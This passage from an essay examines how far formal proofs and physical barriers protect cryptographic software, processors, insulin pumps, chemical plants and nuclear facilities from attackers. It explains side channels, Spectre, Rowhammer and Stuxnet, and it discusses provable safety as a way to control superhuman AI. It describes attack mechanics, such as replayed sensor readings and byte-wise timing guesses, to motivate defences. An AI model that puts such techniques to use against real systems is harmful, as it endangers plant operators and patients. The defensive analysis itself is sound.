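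Independent reviewers found flaws that the automated checks missed. One important specification, which describes Verus's internal language, failed four of six reviews, although the project's own validator reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewers built a working exploit in which two parts of the system read the same text differently. The reviewers were also AI agents, and nearly all of the project's agents used the same model, so they may share blind spots, as the programs with the circle mistake did.

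### Narrower searches and false assurance

Bhargavan argues that proofs let testers and reviewers concentrate on the unverified parts. HACL* supports this well. It has about 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, and users found bugs in the connecting code more often than the developers found them in the specifications. If these 1,800 lines held all the remaining flaws, reviewers could ignore nearly 99% of the library. Attackers could too, but a small area favours defenders, who have a realistic chance of finding every flaw in it. However, HACL*'s users also have to trust the compilers and proof tools, which are much larger than the connecting code.

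CompCert and the three distributed systems are the best evidence for Bhargavan's view. The searches for flaws in them tested whether the proofs' assumptions held in practice, and they did for CompCert's optimising stages and the distributed systems' protocols. Philipp's 44 failed attacks also support that view. The lean-zip result is weaker evidence, since Lean would have prevented most of the memory errors anyway.

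Kobeissi objects that users often cannot see which parts of the software the proofs cover, and calls the result "verification theatre". The libcrux case strongly supports this. Cryspen had advertised "the highest level of assurance", and users who chose its software for that reason would not have guessed that no proof covered the message counter. The status table they could have checked contained a wrong entry. By March 2026 Symbolic Software (2026) had raised its count to 16 flaws, after finding that a client for TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, never checked a server's certificate, so an attacker could have impersonated any site to it. Lean-zip's ZIP crash also supports Kobeissi's objection, because its builders had presented the library as verified from end to end.

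Cryspen replied that its code repositories document what it has proved for each part, that libcrux was an early release, and that it was improving its documentation. The argument over how each side handled the flaws became bitter, and Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* quotes a critic who thought Kobeissi had not acted in good faith. But Cryspen later published its own security advisories with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed, and Bhargavan admitted that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

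I think both views are right, because Bhargavan's is about the code and Kobeissi's is about what buyers believe. False assurance is avoidable. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but says its documentation made the limits of the proofs clear and its developers reran the proofs automatically when the code changed. Philipp goes further and attaches to each program a list of everything its users still have to trust. A tool checks the list against the code and rejects the program if it finds an assumption missing from the list.

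The buyer of a shutdown controller sold as formally verified should ask for a list of the parts the proofs don't cover, and rerun the proofs on the exact version that will be installed in the plant. If the list includes the code that reads incoming messages, an attacker will probably target that code first.

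## Proofs about hardware and the physical world

A buyer with a complete list of the unproved software still has to trust the processor that runs it. Nearly all software proofs, including seL4's, model the machine as registers, memory and instructions that each change the state in a defined way. These models leave out the time a real chip takes, the power it draws and the heat it produces, so an attacker who can observe or influence these effects may achieve what the proof seemed to rule out.

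### What the machine model leaves out

Suppose our controller accepts a new trip point only if the message carries a 16-byte code computed from the message and a secret key. Its makers prove that it rejects every wrong code. But it compares the codes one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a code whose first byte is correct. An attacker who can time the replies needs at most 256 tries for each byte, or 4,096 in total, instead of searching 2¹²⁸ codes. This takes under seven minutes at 10 tries a second, or under six hours if noise forces the attacker to time each try 50 times.

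A side channel is a route by which secrets escape other than through the program's output. A proof that assumes attackers see only the output does not rule out such leaks. The usual remedy is constant-time programming, which keeps secrets from affecting which branch a program takes, which addresses it reads, or the inputs of any instruction whose duration varies. Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, found that "constant time" means different things to different people, and that specifications often assume more protection than the models provide. One such gap involved loading private keys, and Brumley confirmed the leak in OpenSSL and BoringSSL, two widely used cryptographic libraries. Verified code can have this problem too. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, point out that HACL* assumes multiplication always takes the same time, which is false on some processors.

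Spectre, disclosed in 2018, broke a different assumption, that work a processor discards leaves no trace. Suppose a program correctly checks that a position lies inside a buffer before reading the byte there. A processor may predict that the check will pass, read the byte early, and use it to look up one of 256 table entries. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the table entry stays in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker running code on the same machine can then time a read of each entry, and the entry that loads fastest reveals the byte. *Transient-Execution Attacks* attributes such leaks to a gap between a processor's architecture (the interface programmers rely on) and its microarchitecture (the way a particular chip implements that interface).

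Software makers have since added instructions that stop the guessing at sensitive points, and chip makers have changed their designs. But new variants keep appearing, and Lau and colleagues say none of the hardware defences they survey has a verified circuit design. Some Apple processors look for data that resembles a memory address and fetch whatever it points to. Researchers used this to extract keys from four cryptographic programs that followed the constant-time rules.

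Rowhammer lets an attacker change data as well as read it. Proofs assume that memory keeps what a program last wrote to it. In DRAM, the main memory of most computers, repeatedly reading two rows can flip bits in the row between them. If our controller stored its trip point as 260 hundredths of a bar, flipping the bit worth 2,048 would raise it from 2.6 bar to 23.08 bar without any instruction writing to it. Juffinger (2025), in *Side-Channel Security*, says the problem has got worse with every generation of DRAM. Manufacturers added circuits that refresh the rows next to heavily used ones, but researchers have found access patterns that get past several of these. The extra refreshes can also cause measurable delays, which create a new side channel. Many small controllers use other kinds of memory without this fault.

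### A verified device with gaps

Small chips without caches or speculative execution should be easier to model completely. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) describes VRASED, designed for the MSP430, a low-power microcontroller found in cars and utility meters. VRASED lets an operator check remotely whether malware has changed a device's software. The operator sends a challenge, and the device replies with a code computed from the challenge, its memory contents and a secret key. Malware that could read the key could compute the reply expected from a clean device, so a small added circuit allows only the attestation program to use the key.

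The designers described each part of this circuit as a list of states and the allowed moves between them. A program called a model checker then examined every reachable state, and a theorem prover showed that the parts together make attestation secure. The work exposed a flaw in SMART, an earlier design that assumed a device can disable interrupts instantly. Malware could have used the short delay before interrupts were disabled to steal the key.

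The proof has seven axioms, five about the hardware and two about the compiler. One hardware axiom is that a particular register always holds the address of the instruction being executed. The designers stated that the open-source processor they used satisfied the hardware axioms, but verifying the whole processor was outside the project's scope, as were physical attacks.

In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) compared the models of VRASED and Sancus_V with the devices themselves. Sancus_V is a processor design that protects small programs, called enclaves, from all other software on a device, even when an attacker can interrupt them. The researchers found attacks on both systems, and every attack violated a property that the designers had proved. They found more than 16 mismatches and omissions. Some were simple programming errors, and others came from mistakes in the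 reasoning or from attacker abilities that the models left out.

One new attack used direct memory access, which lets a peripheral device read memory without going through the processor. If the device and the processor try to access the same memory at the same time, one of them has to wait, and the attacker can infer from the delay what the protected program is doing. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) suggests that researchers had neglected such leaks in microcontrollers because the chips are so simple.

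Bognar and colleagues ran their attacks on exact simulations of the circuits and published the code, so the gaps are well established. They also published patches but warned that these fix individual flaws and do not rule out others. At least three later designs reuse VRASED and its security arguments, so they may have inherited its flaws.

A tool can now do much of this searching. *Bridging the Gap* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2024) presents one that sends sequences of actions to Sancus, builds a model from the responses, and checks whether an attacker could tell two secrets apart. It found all but one of the known mismatches in Sancus and two new ones. In both new ones, an enclave reset the device, and an attacker with a timer could work out when. The tool doesn't need the source code, so attackers could build something similar, but developers can run it on every new version.

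Busi and colleagues suggested changing the device to match the model, in which a forbidden memory access triggers an exception instead of a reset. Later that year, *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, by a larger group including Busi and Degano, showed that the model itself was wrong. Its example is an enclave that takes one of two paths depending on a secret, and both paths end in a forbidden write.

| | Secret is not zero | Secret is zero |
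|---|---|---|
| Instructions after the branch | Two of 1 cycle each, then a 4-cycle forbidden write | One 6-cycle forbidden write |
| When the exception occurs | After 6 cycles | After 6 cycles |
| What runs first if a timer interrupt arrives in the first cycle | The interrupt handler | The exception handler |

Without interrupts, the two paths look identical. With a well-timed interrupt, an attacker can see which handler runs first and learn whether the secret is zero. The designers had proved on paper that interrupts give an attacker no such advantage. The proposed repair starts the exception handler a fixed time after the forbidden instruction begins. The leak remains, but the two paths now differ even without interrupts, so programmers can see it in the simpler model and avoid writing such code.

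### Putting leakage into the proof

Granite, published in July 2026, includes timing in the theorem. Lau and colleagues start with a contract that lists what may affect a processor's timing, such as the addresses a program reads and the branches it takes. Write L(p, s) for the sequence of these events when a program runs with public data p and secret s, and T(p, s) for what an observer sees on the chip's outputs in every clock cycle. For any public data p, they prove that

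if L(p, s) is the same for every s, then T(p, s) is the same for every s.

The theorem allows an instruction to take any amount of time, as long as that time depends only on information the contract lists as public. For example, a multiplier may finish early when one of its inputs is zero, because the contract lists that fact as public, but its timing can't depend on the inputs in any other way. This rules out timing leaks that nobody has discovered yet, as long as they are visible at the level of clock cycles.

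The processor is fairly simple, with four stages, but it predicts branches and handles interrupts. While verifying it, Lau and colleagues found a gap in their contract. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address stored in a special register, so a program that writes a secret to that register reveals it through what the processor does next. Earlier work on constant-time software had missed this leak, and the proof could not succeed until they added it to the contract.

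They also wrote and verified a tool that checks whether a program is constant-time, which took about two days. Applied to the cipher Salsa20, it gave a single theorem covering both the compiled program and the circuit design. Nobody has to trust the compiler or the contract for that theorem, but it still relies on:

- a simplified model of memory, which excludes effects like Rowhammer
- a model of the outside world and a definition of what the attacker can observe
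- the core of the proof checker Rocq
- about 200 lines of code that translate the verified circuit into Verilog, a language that chip design tools can read.

The proof also does not cover power consumption, timing within a cycle, physical access, or the tools and factory that turn Verilog into a chip. Lau and colleagues have not yet tested the processor in a working system.

Proofs can also cover some physical measurements if they assume a limit on how much the attacker measures. Suppose a chip stores a secret bit s only as two shares, a random bit a and the bit b = s ⊕ a, which is 1 when s and a differ. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so reading one reveals nothing about s, but reading both reveals it. With d + 1 such shares, an attacker who reads any d learns nothing. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2025) describe a standard model of this kind, in which the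 attacker can measure d wires as often as they like. Richter-Brockmann, Feldtkeller and colleagues (2022) built *VERICA*, a tool that checks circuits against attackers who measure and tamper at the same time. These guarantees don't cover an attacker who exceeds the assumed limit, as with the limit of f hostile channels in a voting system.

### Proof against a superhuman adversary

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the much more ambitious claim that proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people. They reasoned that no amount of intelligence lets a system do something mathematically impossible. Like Kleppmann, they would let an untrusted AI write the proofs. They also proposed hardware that runs only code with a valid proof and erases its keys if it senses tampering.

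*Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) proves a small theorem of this kind. On the computer it models, a program can use memory only through capabilities, which are tokens the program cannot forge. A capability includes a permission and the limits b and e of a memory region, and it lets a program read address a only if b ≤ a < e. The paper's method can prove that trusted programs, including a modelled sensor, keep certain guarantees whatever other code runs beside them. The theorem covers every program an adversary could write, so it applies even if a superintelligent AI wrote the program.

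But the theorem applies to a model of the computer. *VeriCHERI* (2024) describes the verification of a real processor design that also uses capabilities. The verification found that the design sometimes split one memory access into two but checked only the first against the limits, so a program could reach past the end of its region. The development team found the same bug independently and fixed it. The verification also found a small timing leak.

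*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm. Britain's research agency ARIA has funded work on these ideas through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

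By 2026 the verifier is the most advanced part, since AI can write proofs about hundreds of programs. World models are good for some digital systems, but they often describe a published design rather than the chip people buy. Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026) checked AMD's technology for protecting a customer's programs from the cloud company that runs them, in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*. They based their model on AMD's specification and assumed the cloud company had set the machine up correctly. Other researchers found an undocumented setting in AMD processors that lets an attacker shift where a protected program keeps its working data. A model based on the published specification could not have included this setting.

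### Objections from the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal guarantees will not extend far into the physical world. Models of physical things, especially living bodies, are approximate. Even a perfect model would need the exact starting state, which nobody can fully measure. Harm is also very hard to define in mathematics. Dickson adds that somebody who receives a proof about a physical machine still has to inspect the machine to know whether the proof applies.

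Supporters can reply that a proof doesn't need an exact model. An engineer can prove that a bridge will hold its load if its steel is above a certain strength, without knowing the exact strength of each beam. Conservative bounds like this allow for approximate models and uncertain starting states, but they reduce performance somewhat. Supporters can also choose to prove narrow properties, such as a speed limit, that don't require a definition of harm.

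Their answer to the inspection problem is hardware that reports its own state and senses tampering. Today's commercial hardware offers little support for this approach. The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to read all the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that fully updated machines use to prove they are genuine. Wilke shows in a dissertation that brief access to a server's memory modules was enough to forge an AMD machine's reports about its own state, although Intel machines were protected against that attack. An enclosure that erased the keys when someone opened it might have stopped both attacks. But finding out whether it detects every way in takes physical testing, and a patient attacker can buy several enclosures and practise on them.

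### An insulin pump

Suppose an insulin pump accepts commands from a phone that an attacker fully controls. Inside the pump, a small, separate limiter counts the motor's steps, each of which delivers about 0.05 units of insulin. The designers want the patient to receive no more than 10 units in any hour, whatever commands the phone sends.

They can prove that the limiter never allows more than N steps in any 60 minutes on its own clock. If each step delivered exactly 0.05 units, N could be 200. If a step may deliver up to 5% more, they can choose N = 190, because 190 × 0.0525 is 9.975 units. The approximate model reduces the patient's maximum dose by 5%.

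The design must also allow for error in the clock. An attacker could order 190 steps at once, wait for the limiter's hour to end, and order another 190. If the clock runs 10% fast, that hour lasts less than 55 minutes, and the patient gets almost 20 units within a real hour. The proof would still be correct, because it only covers hours as measured by the limiter's own clock. Counting over 66 minutes on that clock instead of 60 solves the problem, provided the clock never runs more than 10% fast.

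The starting state is harder to bound. Insulin is sold in several strengths, one of them five times as concentrated as the usual kind. If somebody fills the pump with it, the limiter will allow about 50 units an hour. A cartridge that fits only one strength would reduce this risk, but people can refill cartridges.

| Claim | What a proof could cover | What people must assume or measure |
|---|---|---|
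| The limiter allows at most 190 steps in 66 minutes on its clock | The program and, with a method like Granite's, the circuit design | The chip matches the design, and its memory keeps its contents |
| The patient gets at most 10 units in an hour | The arithmetic, given the tolerances | The step size, the clock and the strength of the insulin, and that insulin flows only when the motor turns |
| Only the doctor can change the limit | The check on the doctor's code | The key has not leaked, and nobody has opened the pump |
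| The dose is safe for this patient | Only what follows from a model of the patient's body | Meals, exercise, illness, earlier doses and the accuracy of the model |

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument works well for the first claim. An attacker who can only send orders from the phone, however capable, cannot get a 191st step unless one of the assumptions fails. A hospital might also want remote evidence that the pump ran the limiter's code. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) describes a way to provide this even when malware controls the rest of the device's software. The method builds on VRASED, so it also depends on VRASED's assumptions about the chip.

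Dickson's objections are strongest for the last claim. Ten units of insulin in an hour could kill a small child who hasn't eaten, while an adult with high insulin needs may require more than that after a large meal. A very low limit would not be safe either, because too little insulin can also be fatal. A doctor has to choose the limit for each patient, and the proof can only guarantee that the pump stays within it.

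A laboratory machine that makes DNA to order, and must refuse dangerous orders, is a harder case than the pump, where one number limits much of the danger. The DNA machine's makers could prove that it rejects every sequence on a list and that nobody can change the list without the right key. But the list has to anticipate what an attacker might try to build, and the makers could not prove that every sequence missing from it is harmless, because that depends on biology nobody fully understands. A customer might also order harmless-looking pieces from several machines and join them, so a complete specification would have to cover what happens outside the machine.

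## Safe shutdown and barriers that software cannot override

An insulin pump whose reservoir holds only 10 units cannot give a patient more than that between refills, whatever happens to its limiter, its clock or the phone that controls it. This is passive protection, which works through physical properties such as size, weight or stiffness. It needs no power, program or operator, so it has no code for an attacker to search. But the patient has to refill the pump several times a day.

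Many passive devices put a system into its safe state, which for our chemical plant means that the feed pumps are stopped and the pressure is released. Designers of dangerous plants also use defence in depth, several layers of protection that would all have to fail before anyone was harmed.

### Three protections for one vessel

Suppose the plant's owner keeps the controller that opens a relief valve at 2.6 bar and adds two more protections. The first is a hardwired trip, a pressure switch that cuts power to the feed pumps at 2.8 bar. The second is another relief valve, which a spring holds shut over an opening of 10 square centimetres. The spring pushes with 300 newtons, about the weight of 30 kilograms. The vessel's contents push back with the same force at 3 bar, so any higher pressure opens the valve.

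| Protection | What makes it act | What an attacker would have to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable trip | Code compares sensor readings with a stored trip point | The program, the trip point or the readings, possibly from another country |
| Hardwired trip | A switch breaks an electrical circuit | The switch, relay or wiring, at the plant |
| Spring-loaded relief valve | Pressure overcomes a spring | The spring or the pipes on either side of it, at the plant |

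The spring valve doesn't receive messages, so no message can keep it shut. An attacker who searches a copy of the controller's firmware for flaws could also buy a copy of the valve, but would not find such a message even with years of study and a better search tool.

The valve can still fail through wear. Suppose it sticks on 1 demand in 100 and the controller independently fails on 1 in 150. Leaving the hardwired trip aside, both fail on 1 demand in 15,000. An attacker who disables the controller raises this 150-fold, to 1 in 100. If the attacker does the same at 100 similar plants, there is a 63% chance that at least one valve sticks.

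The physical safeguard also needs enough capacity to handle an attack. Designers often size relief valves for one failure at a time. If our valve can release material only as fast as one feed pump adds it, an intruder who runs two pumps at full speed can keep raising the pressure even with the valve fully open. A designer who expects attacks has to size the valve for every combination of pumps and heaters that software can switch on, or physically prevent some of those combinations.

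### Starting from the worst outcome

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (INL) spent years closing vulnerabilities in energy infrastructure before deciding they could not patch them all, according to *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), an article INL published. They instead developed a method for finding a physical backstop. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes the method's four steps, which would apply to our plant as follows.

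1. Choose the worst outcomes. The team assumes that an attacker already has every password, understands the plant and has plenty of money. It scores possible events by the harm they would do, such as deaths, cost or length of outage, and sets aside how likely an attack is. For our plant, a burst vessel would probably come first.
2. Map everything that could contribute to that outcome, including pumps, sensors, workstations and suppliers, and look for things that staff trust without checking.
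3. Plan the attack in detail. The team works out which devices the attacker would alter, what information this would take, and where it is easiest to get. Reports on past mechanical failures are especially useful to an attacker, because they explain how the equipment breaks.
4. Make the outcome impossible to cause through software. If that can't be done, find ways to detect the attack, contain it and recover.

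Freeman and colleagues describe a tank filled by a pump that a programmable controller operates. If overfilling is the worst outcome, engineers can install a separate float switch that physically disconnects the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. No command to the controller can then overfill the tank. The *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* extends this approach to a system's whole life, and is written for the engineers who design physical equipment rather than for security specialists.

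The method saves a lot of effort. Oberhaus describes a study of a natural gas company in which the team analysed thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the threat to a few compressor stations and digital devices. By July 2025, INL had completed more than 35 training and security projects with utilities and military sites. That number shows demand for the method, but doesn't measure how many attacks it has prevented.

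The method depends on choosing the right outcome to prevent in the first step. The float switch stops an attacker from overfilling the tank, but not from emptying it just before the fire brigade needs the water. Someone standing beside the tank could also tie up the float. Freeman and colleagues tell teams to assume that the attacker has physical access, yet they claim only that the switch stops an attack "by cyber means alone".

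### Unsafe actions, whatever their cause

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more systematic way to find the outcomes that need a barrier. In a chapter of *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (Bieder and Pettersen Gould, 2020), she argues that many accidents happen because parts that each work as designed interact dangerously. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore looks for unsafe control actions instead of broken components.

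The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the system states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part. For every command in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. The table shows these four ways for Leveson's example of an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes and for our controller.

| Way a command can be unsafe | Automatic brakes | Command to open the relief valve |
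|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No braking after landing | Valve stays shut at 2.6 bar |
| Given when harmful | Braking during take-off | Valve opens while someone is working beside the outlet |
| Badly timed | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Valve opens after 10 seconds instead of 2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Braking ends while the aircraft is still fast | Valve closes before the pressure has fallen |

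Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the brakes might not engage after landing because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and their sensors don't detect the landing. An attacker could cause the same failure by faking the wheel-speed signal. STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, adds such deliberate causes at this stage and leaves the earlier stages unchanged.

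Leveson concludes that intent matters very little, since an explosion does the same damage whether or not somebody meant it. This holds for a spring valve, which opens at 3 bar whether the excess pressure is accidental or deliberate. Intent matters more for other defences. A second wheel-speed sensor helps when the first one breaks, but does little against an attacker who can fake both signals. Leveson says STPA has done better than traditional methods in all of about a hundred comparisons. But an analyst can list only the deliberate causes that somebody thinks of, so it seems wise to use STPA to find the dangerous commands and then put a physical limit on the worst of them.

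### Layers in reactors and weapons

The nuclear industry has relied on defence in depth for decades. Nuclear Engineering International lists five levels in the version used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Operators first try to prevent abnormal conditions, then to detect and control them. If that fails, safety systems at the third level protect the reactor core. The fourth level limits the consequences of a severe accident, and the fifth limits the harm from any radiation that escapes.

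A reactor needs these layers partly because shutting it down does not make it safe immediately. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 7% of its full-power output, so it still has to be cooled. Plants have several ways to do this, such as electric pumps with backup diesel generators and, in some designs, tanks that drain by gravity. An attacker would have to defeat all of them to cause a meltdown.

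*Cybersecurity of the civil nuclear sector* (Dias, Hakmeh and Messmer, 2024), a report for the policy institute Chatham House, concludes that there is "only a small possibility" of a cyber operation causing a meltdown or a major release of radiation, because reactors have redundant protections such as backup cooling. The report doesn't calculate this probability, and for its judgement it cites the World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry. I still find the the judgement convincing for plants whose backups work without software.

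The layers have to be independent, though. The IAEA's *Application of the principle of defence in depth in nuclear safety* (2024) warns that small modular reactors, which manufacturers build in factories and can install in groups, may be more prone to common-cause failures. Several reactors may share a control room or a cooling pool. If regulators set safety limits for the failure of one reactor and a single cause damages three, the consequences outside the site could be unacceptable. But these designs rely more on passive cooling, which tends to fail gradually, whereas a pump may stop suddenly.

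Dependencies can also be hard to see. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, observes that the fences and other barriers around a nuclear site look like separate layers but only detect or delay an intruder. They all depend on guards arriving in time, so an attacker who keeps the guards away weakens every layer at once.

US nuclear weapons use passive protection to prevent accidental detonation. A strong link is a switch that isolates the detonators from electrical energy until it receives a particular pattern of signals, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Engineers build it to keep working through a severe accident. A weak link is a component that the weapon needs to detonate, and engineers design it to fail early. In a fire, the weak link should fail permanently before the strong link does, so that the weapon cannot detonate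 even if the isolation later breaks down.

The weak link works the same way whether a fire is accidental or deliberate. The signal pattern gives less protection against an attacker. It is designed to be unlikely to occur by accident, but someone who knows the pattern and has the means to send it can do so on purpose. Weapons therefore have separate coded locks against unauthorised use.

### Stuxnet

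Stuxnet, malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, attacked the plant's protection system. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, worked out what the malware was meant to do from its code and pictures of the plant. Natanz enriched uranium gas in groups of 164 fragile centrifuges. When one began to vibrate, the protection system closed three valves around it so that the others could keep running. The system isolated centrifuges so often that pressure could build up in the rest, so the Iranians added exhaust valves to release the excess gas.

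Stuxnet crossed an air gap. The earliest known version probably arrived on an engineer's laptop, or on a USB stick with an infected configuration file. Once inside the controllers, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so operators saw nothing unusual and the automatic alarms were not triggered. While the loop played, it closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*. Gas kept flowing into the other centrifuges but could not get out.

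The exhaust valves should have relieved the pressure, but each was controlled by a small controller with adjustable settings. Langner thinks that Stuxnet changed the calibration so that these controllers registered any pressure as normal. Nobody can recalibrate a spring over a network. But a spring-loaded relief valve that opened to the atmosphere would have let air in at Natanz, because centrifuges run in a near vacuum and the gas turns solid at about 0.1 bar, well below the pressure of the outside air. Engineers would have needed a mechanical valve that responded to very small forces and led to an evacuated tank.

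A later version attacked the rotors. It raised their speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them to 120 rpm and brought them back up, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. Leveson suggests that a mechanical speed limiter would have been an effective defence. However, a physical barrier protects only against the harm its designers had in mind. A speed limiter would have stopped the first of these attacks, but not the second, which never exceeded the normal speed, nor the earlier attack on the pressure.

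Leveson's other suggestion, an analogue speed gauge, would have revealed both rotor attacks to anyone watching it. Stuxnet stopped the normal control program while it changed the speeds, so any display that relied on that program would have kept showing the last normal value, while a gauge wired directly to the machine would have shown the actual speed.

Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage Stuxnet did. Dias and colleagues call it one of the few cyber operations known to have caused physical damage. Langner says the outcome is unclear, because there is no information on how many controllers it infected and the centrifuges were already breaking down for other reasons.

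### Getting around a physical barrier

To remove the spring valve safely for its necessary testing, a technician first closes another valve in the pipe beneath it. If the technician forgets to reopen this lower valve, the vessel has no mechanical protection, even if the spring is in perfect condition. Many plants therefore lock the lower valve open.

An attacker could cause a similar mistake without visiting the plant. Suppose the maintenance database lists the valve's opening pressure as 3 bar, and an intruder changes this to 30. At the next service, a careful technician sets the spring to the new figure, so the attack succeeds even though the valve contains no software. A metal plate on the vessel, stamped with the correct pressure, would let the technician check the database figure.

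Suppliers can also introduce flaws. A dishonest or careless manufacturer might deliver a batch of springs that are too stiff, and a plant that fitted them to all its relief valves would have a common-cause failure. Testing each valve on a bench before installing it would catch this. Replacement parts can also add software to a protection that had none, as when a plant replaces an old pressure switch with a "smart" one that contains a processor.

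These attacks depend on people, take longer than sending a message, and are harder to repeat at a hundred plants at once. AI may make it easier to write a convincing work order or impersonate a supplier, but somebody still has to turn the screw, and that person may notice that 30 bar is an odd figure for a vessel that runs below 3.

### Shutdown as a target

An attacker can use a barrier that shuts the plant down to stop production. An intruder who controls the feed pumps can remotely trigger even the hardwired trip by raising the pressure to 2.8 bar, and the trip then stops the plant as designed. Triton's attackers lost their access after causing a shutdown they probably did not want, but an attacker who wants shutdowns can keep causing them.

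After the fifth false trip in a month, a manager may be tempted to bypass the controller until somebody finds the cause. If pressure rises dangerously once every 10 years, a working controller fails to stop a rise about once in 1,500 years. If the manager bypasses it for a month, the chance of a dangerous rise in that time is about 1 in 120, which is about as much risk as 12 years of normal operation. An attacker who caused the false trips to get the controller bypassed would then cause a dangerous rise deliberately, so the risk would be much higher.

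Natanz gives some support to this worry. Its protection system isolated centrifuges so often that operators were used to seeing failed ones on their screens, and engineers built a workaround to keep the plant running. They didn't switch off the protection, but operators could more easily miss an attack that looked like the usual trouble.

Some simple rules reduce the temptation to bypass safety devices. The hardwired trip and the controller can have separate bypass switches that cannot be used at the same time, and a bypass can end automatically after a few hours. The spring valve should have no bypass while the vessel is in use. The owner also has to find out quickly whether a trip was caused deliberately, which the first victims of the Triton malware failed to do.

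Shutting down a nuclear reactor puts it in a safe state but can harm people far from the plant. Dias and colleagues warn that losing a nuclear plant could disrupt the grid, and with it hospitals and transport. NS Energy adds that a nuclear plant's heavy rotating machinery helps keep the grid's frequency and voltage steady, so customers may lose power even when other stations can generate enough. An attacker who could trip several reactors on a cold evening would do a great deal of harm without releasing any radiation, including to patients in a hospital with a failing backup generator.

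### When stopping is dangerous

Some systems have no simple safe state. In Leveson's braking example, an aircraft taking off reaches a point, V1, after which it is safer to continue than to stop. A device that cut the engines and applied the brakes whenever it detected a fault would protect the aircraft before V1 but endanger it afterwards.

Heinz Wipf, in another chapter of the same book, describes ambulance helicopters that fly near obstacles in poor visibility. Weight limits and terrain often leave them with satellite signals as their only means of navigation. An attacker can jam the signals or send false ones that gradually lead the crew off course. The crew can't stop in mid-air to work out where they are, so before they enter cloud they need a second way to find their position that does not use the same radio signals.

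A spring-loaded valve can stop a ventilator from pumping air at a pressure that would injure the patient's lungs, whatever the ventilator's software does. But this kind of passive protection cannot keep the patient breathing if an attacker stops the machine. Hospitals therefore keep a hand-operated bag near the bed, which a nurse has to reach within a few minutes. This works for one patient, but not if an attacker stops 40 ventilators at once and only 10 nurses are on duty.

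Passive barriers are therefore good at enforcing a maximum, such as a pressure, a speed or a dose. They are much less useful when people depend on a service continuing. Keeping a service running during an attack takes spare capacity that doesn't share the attacked software, and this costs more than a simple passive device such as a spring.

### Nuclear concerns in 2026

In 2026 Fuming Jiang, an IAEA official who coordinates safety and security, told NDTV that "there has been hacking of nuclear power plants". The known incidents vary considerably in seriousness.

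| Incident | What the malware or intruders reached | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse power plant, US, 2003 | Management and operational computer systems, by accident, through a consultant's infected device | Infection by a worm |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, discovered 2010 | Industrial controllers | Probably broken centrifuges |
| Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, South Korea, 2014 | Company data | Theft of reactor blueprints and staff details; the government said no control systems were reached |
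| Kudankulam power plant, India, 2019 | Administrative network | Spying; the control systems were unaffected |

None of these incidents released radiation, and all happened before AI models could search for software flaws. The list is probably incomplete, because operators and governments are reluctant to disclose them. The third step of INL's method assumes that an attacker will collect information like the stolen Korean blueprints.

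The danger from AI is so far a forecast. NDTV says that AI could speed up reconnaissance and produce malware that adapts to its target, but gives no example of either at a nuclear plant. The forecast is reasonable, since AI already finds flaws cheaply in industrial networking software and plants are slow to install patches.

Small modular reactors could make this worse. Dias and colleagues say that manufacturers intend some of them to run without any staff on site, which often rules out an air gap. Others will have small crews. Lusk (2026), in *How Hollywood-Style “Break in” Rooms Are Securing the Future of Nuclear*, explains that each operator then has authority over more of the plant, so one dishonest or deceived person can do more harm. INL uses a simulator to show operators how a few cyberattacks on door locks and sensors could help someone break in physically. That combination is the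 most worrying for a plant that relies on physical barriers, because it can bring an attacker within reach of them. These are exercises, however, and the newer designs have better passive cooling, and their designers considered cybersecurity from the start. I expect the passive cooling to matter more than the remote connection for the risk of a meltdown, though the connection matters more for false shutdowns.

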